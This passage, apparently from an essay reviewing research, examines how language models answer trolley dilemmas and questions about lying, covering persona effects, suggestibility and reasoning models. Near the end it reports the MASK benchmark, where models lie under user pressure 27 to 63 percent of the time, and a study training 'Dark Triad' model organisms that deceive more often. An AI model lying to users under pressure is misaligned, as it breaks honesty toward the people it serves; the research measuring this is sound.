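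GPT-4 essentially ignored the instruction to decide on deontological grounds and kept giving utilitarian answers. GPT-3.5 was easier to influence but often refused to decide. The newest of the three, o3-mini, followed the deontological instruction but did not balance deontological and utilitarian concerns when told to. A judge could therefore get o3-mini to apply an absolute ban, but not the moderate position that many legal systems and threshold deontologists prefer.

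Engel and colleagues counted a refusal to decide as a decision not to intervene. This matters most for GPT-3.5. If an instruction about human dignity made it refuse more often, it would look like the model was following the instruction, even though it had not adopted the principle or applied it to the case.

A model's verdict can also change with the identity it is told to adopt. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (2025), Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues told three small open models to answer as people of different ages, genders and nationalities, "with all the typical stereotypes". In the footbridge case, Ministral 8B pushed the man about 91% of the time as a Brazilian and 29% as a French person. Llama 3.1 8B pushed him 81% of the time as a French person (author's arithmetic from the published differences). Among real French visitors to the Moral Machine, 46% chose to push. The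 two models missed that figure in opposite directions, so they can't both have been reproducing French opinion. Hatemo and colleagues also translated the prompts, so some of the differences between nationalities may come from the language.

### Rehearsed answers and real choices

Many textbooks, blogs and research papers discuss the footbridge case, and the models have almost certainly learned from them. Madur warns that agreement on the classic cases may partly reflect memorised answers, and Neuman and colleagues think that famous dilemmas may trigger "well-rehearsed summaries". A model could accept pulling the lever, reject the push and explain that the man is not a mere means just by repeating the standard discussion from an introductory course, without weighing anything up. Himmelreich described the scene instead of naming it, but the description is famous too. Unfamiliar cases that differ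 in one feature would be a better test.

Sending GPT-4o the same prompt a thousand times is more like questioning one person a thousand times than questioning a thousand people. It gives a precise estimate of how that version answers that prompt on that day, but the margin of error doesn't cover the much larger changes that a new wording can produce. It also doesn't cover differences between models or over time. Himmelreich's figures describe OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in Madur's comparison date from spring 2026.

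Even if a language model gave a stable verdict on an unfamiliar case, it would only be judging or advising. It would not be pushing anyone or pulling a lever, and it would lose nothing by saying yes. People's answers to written dilemmas don't reliably predict what they do, and there is no particular reason to expect models to be more consistent. A researcher could test this by asking a language model whether it should push, then letting it control the agent in Ecoffet and Lehman's grid and comparing its moves with its answer.

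In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, researchers asked it in several wordings whether to sacrifice one person to save five. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and that its advice affected what readers thought was right.

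## Language models asked whether to lie, and how they respond to numbers

Most of the language models that rejected the push accepted the lever, but neither act requires a lie. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a case that does in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, 15 versions of the switch case, all with five lives against one, that differ only in how the trolley is diverted. In one, the rescuer has to deceive the conductor emotionally. The model answered, "The right thing to do is to lie to the conductor," and rated its confidence 8 out of 10.

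These are its verdicts on all 15:

| Kind of method | Recommended | No clear recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sabotaging the rail with a crowbar; pushing a concrete barrier onto the tracks | Pulling a lever |
| Technological | Breaking a laser beam that triggers a safety system | Pressing a button; overriding the software |
| Psychological or social | Lying to the conductor; bribing a bystander with $10,000; activating a hypnotic trigger | None |
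| Indirect | Sounding a siren that disorients the conductor; setting off a demolition charge | Changing the signal lights |
| Institutional | Ordering a soldier to pull the lever; giving an authorisation code; using a hospital's emergency protocol | None |

The model recommended the lie but gave an unclear answer on the plain lever, which is odd if it treats lying as an extra wrong. However, Dasdan and colleagues analysed only one answer to each version, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time. If the four unclear answers had fallen at random among the 15 versions, the chance of a clear answer on the lie and an unclear one on the lever would still have been about one in five (author's arithmetic). Himmelreich's results for the push also suggest caution, because small changes of wording there turned refusals into verdicts.

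This lie is also easier to justify than the lie to the guard. Telling it is enough to divert the trolley, so the rescuer doesn't have to push anyone afterwards, and the one person's death is a side effect.

Dasdan and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens inside the model. They used Transluce, a platform that describes what each of a model's neurons (its small processing units) responds to and groups neurons with similar descriptions. Groups with moral titles made up 18.3% of the total for the lie, the highest share for any method, compared with an average of 12.9%. We can't conclude from this that the model recognised lying as a moral problem, because the titles were about killing and moral dilemmas in general. The measurement also covered both the question and the model's answer, so moral language in the answer could have raised the figure. The researchers didn't test whether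 these neurons influenced the verdict.

### A friend in the house and a mother with dementia

In *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, Tlaie (2024) gave eight language models a version of Kant's murderer at the door. He told them that they were hiding a friend from an aggressor who had just knocked, and asked whether they should lie or tell the truth, "adhering to moral law". In the same prompt, he also asked whether intentions or consequences matter in a decision, and whether ethics should be flexible.

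Two language models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then assigned each answer to one of eight schools of ethics. GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the eight models tested, so it helped classify its own answers. Across all the study's dilemmas, the companies' closed models leaned towards utilitarianism and the open models towards deontology. This classification is a poor guide to whether a model would lie to the aggressor, because a deontologist can approve of that lie, as Korsgaard does. The assigned school also often changed when Tlaie repeated a question. The models he tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now several generations old.

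The more recent *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) uses a gentler lie. In its scenario, your mother has late-stage dementia and only days to live. Every morning she wakes up terrified and asks where her husband is, because she has forgotten that he died five years ago. You tell her he is at the grocery store. Nobody's life depends on this lie, and it is meant to comfort the person it deceives, so it resembles Levine and Schweitzer's prosocial lies more than the lie to the guard.

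Nokhiz and colleagues tested whether models apply one moral theory consistently. They wrote three prompts about the mother in the language of duty and three in the language of results, and gave each to three fairly small open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used another language model to help translate the answers into formal logic, then compared each model's three answers under each theory in pairs. They found conflicts in seven of the nine pairs for duty but only one of nine for results. Lying seemed especially difficult for the models to judge in terms of duty, since the duty prompts for the study's other three scenarios (library budgets, hospital funding and dismissing an employee) produced conflicts in two of 27 pairs.

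The 78% figure overstates the inconsistency, because a single answer that conflicts with a model's other two puts two of its three pairs in conflict. GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral each had exactly two conflicting pairs, so one stray answer from each could account for their results.

The standard for consistency was also strict. In one example, Llama first said that whether the lie was right depended on motives and consequences. It then said this depended on weighing honesty against protecting the mother, considering the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues counted this as a conflict because the two conditions do not mean the same thing. But both can hold at once, and a thoughtful person might easily say both in one conversation.

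The two prompts in that example also differ in substance. One describes lying as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth, and the other describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with the question "Is this morally correct?" A model that leans towards whichever duty the prompt mentions is suggestible, which is a fault in an adviser, but someone who believes in both duties would also find the case hard. Models may not fully understand why people tell such lies. On *TactfulToM* (2025), a test of how well models understand white lies, they did worse than people, particularly at recognising the emotional motive.

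### Talking a model out of a deception

A small informal test measured suggestibility more directly. Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen 2.5 72B answered ten dilemmas three times each, then answered again after being given a strong argument for the other side. In one dilemma, taken from Sophocles, an envoy must decide whether to deceive an abandoned veteran to get back his bow and end a war. Like the lie to the guard, this deception harms its victim to help other people, though it doesn't lead directly to his death.

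In all nine initial answers, the models approved of the deception. When given the counterargument that deceiving the veteran again would repeat the original injustice of abandoning him, Llama changed its answer all three times, while Mistral and Qwen never did.

The models also approved of a commander using fake peace talks to make an enemy lower its guard, but disapproved of a city's leaders spreading a false story about its origins to calm class conflict. All nine answers agreed in each case, and counterarguments changed only one of the nine. The models therefore didn't treat all deception alike, although three answers per model are too few to show how firm these views are.

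Llama may have changed its answer about the veteran because the argument was good, or because it tends to agree with whatever it reads last. Giving it a worthless argument in equally confident language would help to separate the two explanations. If it changed its answer then too, the original change would not be evidence of how it judges deception.

### Saving the larger group

Dasdan and colleagues kept the numbers at five against one throughout. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) varied the numbers in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, but their case involves no lie and no push. The brakes of a self-driving car fail, the car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model has to say which group the car should save. The 640 versions vary the people's age, sex, fitness and social status as well as the size of each group. In 320 of them the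 groups differ in size, with one person against either two or five.

On average, the models saved the larger group 64% of the time when they had to decide before explaining, and 79% when they reasoned first. Choosing at random would give 50%. Llama 3.1 8B, which would lie to the conductor to save five people, saved the larger group only 58% of the time even when it reasoned first.

The car, like Foot's tram driver, will kill someone whichever group it saves, so someone who opposes the push can save the larger group every time without contradicting herself. A high score shows that a model takes numbers into account when no other consideration conflicts, but not that it would ever break a constraint to save more people.

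The score also doesn't measure how sensitive a model is to the stakes, because it combines choices involving two people with those involving five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model saves two people over one 64% of the time and five over one 94% of the time. With equal numbers of each kind of case, it scores 79%. A model that saves the larger group 79% of the time whatever its size gets the same score, though only the first model responds to the stakes. When a model refused or used the wrong format, Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times in all, so refusals like those that complicated Himmelreich's figures don't appear in the score.

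They then compared six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that were told to reason step by step. The table shows how often each saved the larger group.

| Ordinary model | Saved the larger group | Reasoning model | Saved the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | R1 Llama 8B | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | R1 Llama 70B | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 77% | QwQ 32B | 93% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 92% | Same model, thinking on | 94% |
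| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | DeepSeek R1 | 96% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 95% | Same model, thinking on | 100% |

The reasoning model scored higher in all six pairs. But the three large gains all came from pairs of models with different training, and the ordinary models in those pairs had the most room to improve. In the two pairs where the researchers switched thinking on in the same model, the gains were 2 and 5 percentage points. This fits Madur's finding that thinking changes few verdicts.

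Other kinds of training can also raise the score. Samway and colleagues compared four models before and after training on examples of preferred and rejected answers. All four saved the larger group more often afterwards, by 4 to 13 points. The researchers also compared a fifth model with 12 existing versions, each trained on a different set of preferences. The versions' scores ranged from 2 points lower than the original model's to 9 points higher.

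### The reasons that models give

Samway and colleagues classified the models' explanations with a method they called MoralLens, which sorts reasons into 16 types and labels each type as consequentialist or deontological. For example, saving the greatest number is consequentialist and saving the vulnerable is deontological. A language model did the sorting, and its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample. Each tested model gets a score from -1, if all its reasons are deontological, to 1, if they are all consequentialist.

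The models' reasons averaged 0.23 when they explained themselves after deciding and 0.05 when they reasoned first, where a lower score means more deontological reasons. Yet they saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first. If the labels described what drives the choices, we would expect the models to save the larger group less often when their reasons were more deontological.

The labels probably explain part of this. Egalitarianism is classified as a deontological reason, but the models that cited it more often also tended to save the larger group more often. This is unsurprising, because if every life counts equally, five count for more than one. Utilitarians also count everyone's well-being equally, so one of their own principles has been labeled deontological. An explanation written after the choice may also be a justification that is easy to produce. It could then mention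 the number of lives even if something else, such as a preference for doctors over criminals, determined the choice.

The more capable models gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size and more deontological ones when the groups were equal. When both groups have two people, a model can't decide by counting lives, so it has to find another reason or say that the choice should be random. The change in reasons therefore needn't mean that the models switch moral theories.

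### Numbers, identities and debate

Changing who the people are can alter a model's verdict even when the numbers stay the same. Dasdan and colleagues also gave Llama 16 lever cases in which the five people and the one differed in traits such as religion, wealth and age. It recommended pulling the lever in eight and made no clear choice in seven. In the remaining case, it chose to do nothing rather than sacrifice one homeless person to save five wealthy people, though it was willing to sacrifice one wealthy person for five homeless people. Neuman and colleagues saw a similar pattern across their eight models. The models agreed most when the prompt strongly suggested a numerical answer and less when they had to compare different kinds of lives.

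Details that hardly affect the outcome can also change answers. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how people and models change their answers to 20 scenarios when researchers add information. People shifted most when the new information spelled out severe harm. In a scenario about banning someone, a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the answers of models in the GPT-4 and Claude series. A larger death toll usually makes a story more distressing, so a model might be reacting to the distress rather than the number of deaths.

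In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues compared how much weight models and people give to the number of lives at stake. Five models voted privately on 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas about self-driving cars. When they disagreed, they debated the case for up to five rounds. The researchers calculated how much more likely a group was to be spared if it was larger, and compared this with the choices of human visitors to the Moral Machine. The models' private votes differed from the human figure by about 6 percentage points, and their votes after debate differed by 26. The researchers attribute the wider gap to the debate, which they say replaced graded preferences with simple rules.

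Some of that increase would have occurred without debate, because a group decision is usually more extreme than the votes behind it. If five models each independently save the larger group 75% of the time, a majority of them will save it in about 90% of cases (author's arithmetic). The effect of persuasion is the difference between the debated decisions and a simple majority vote.

A good test of stakes sensitivity would keep the act the same and change only the number of lives. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), a study of language models, uses two suitable lever cases from the website *Absurd Trolley Problems*. In the first, pulling the lever kills one person to save five, and 73% of about 15 million votes on the site were for pulling it. In the second, it kills four to save five, and support was still 68%. This 5-point drop is far smaller than the 21 or 22 points Ryazanov and colleagues found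 between similar choices, perhaps because visitors treat the site as a game. Researchers could compare a model's drop with either figure. To make the same comparison for a lie or a push, they would need new stories, since Samway and colleagues and Todorov and colleagues varied the numbers only in car crashes.

### Approving of a lie and telling one

Llama was not lying when it recommended lying to the conductor, and its answer may have been its sincere view of the story. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tested whether models themselves lie. A statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes, so they first had to find out what the model believes.

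To test whether a model lies, the researchers ask it about a fact several times in neutral terms and check that its answers agree. In a separate prompt, they pressure it to say something false about the same fact, for example while drafting a press statement. If the statement contradicts the model's neutral answers, they count it as a lie. They count evasive replies separately, so the test distinguishes lying from keeping quiet, which Kant's example does not.

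Across 1,500 such tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied 27% of the time, GPT-4o 45% and Grok 2 63%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest. These figures describe models available in early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations.

The pressure in these tests comes from a user or a task, and no one will die if the model tells the truth. A model's willingness to lie in them may not match its judgment about lying to the guard. It could lie readily in a press statement because it follows instructions, and still say that lying to the guard is wrong. Training can also change how often a model lies without directly teaching it a new view about lying. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), ordinary models told deceptive lies in 34% of trials of a deception task. After researchers trained them to show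 narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits, the rate rose to about 48% (author's arithmetic).

### A language model in front of the guard

None of these tests requires a language model to lie to a guard and then decide whether to push. Llama's conductor case ends after a single answer, so the model never has to act on its recommendation and can't make the mistake that Ecoffet and Lehman found, which was lying and then failing to push.

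A researcher could give the model the guard case in two stages. In the first, the model decides whether to lie. If it lies, the guard steps aside and the model decides whether to push. Suppose, for illustration, that a model lies 80% of the time and pushes 10% of the time once it reaches the man. In 72% of runs, it would lie but not push, so the lie would achieve nothing. A model that planned ahead would lie only when it was going to push.

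Telling the model about the push from the start in half of the runs would help to explain any wasted lies, where it lies but then refuses to push. If these became rare in those runs, the model had probably not predicted that the lie would lead to the push. If they stayed common, it had either failed to predict its own refusal or judged the lie and the push separately. Repeating the test with 2, 10 and 1,000 people on the track would show whether higher stakes make the model more likely to push, or only more likely to lie.
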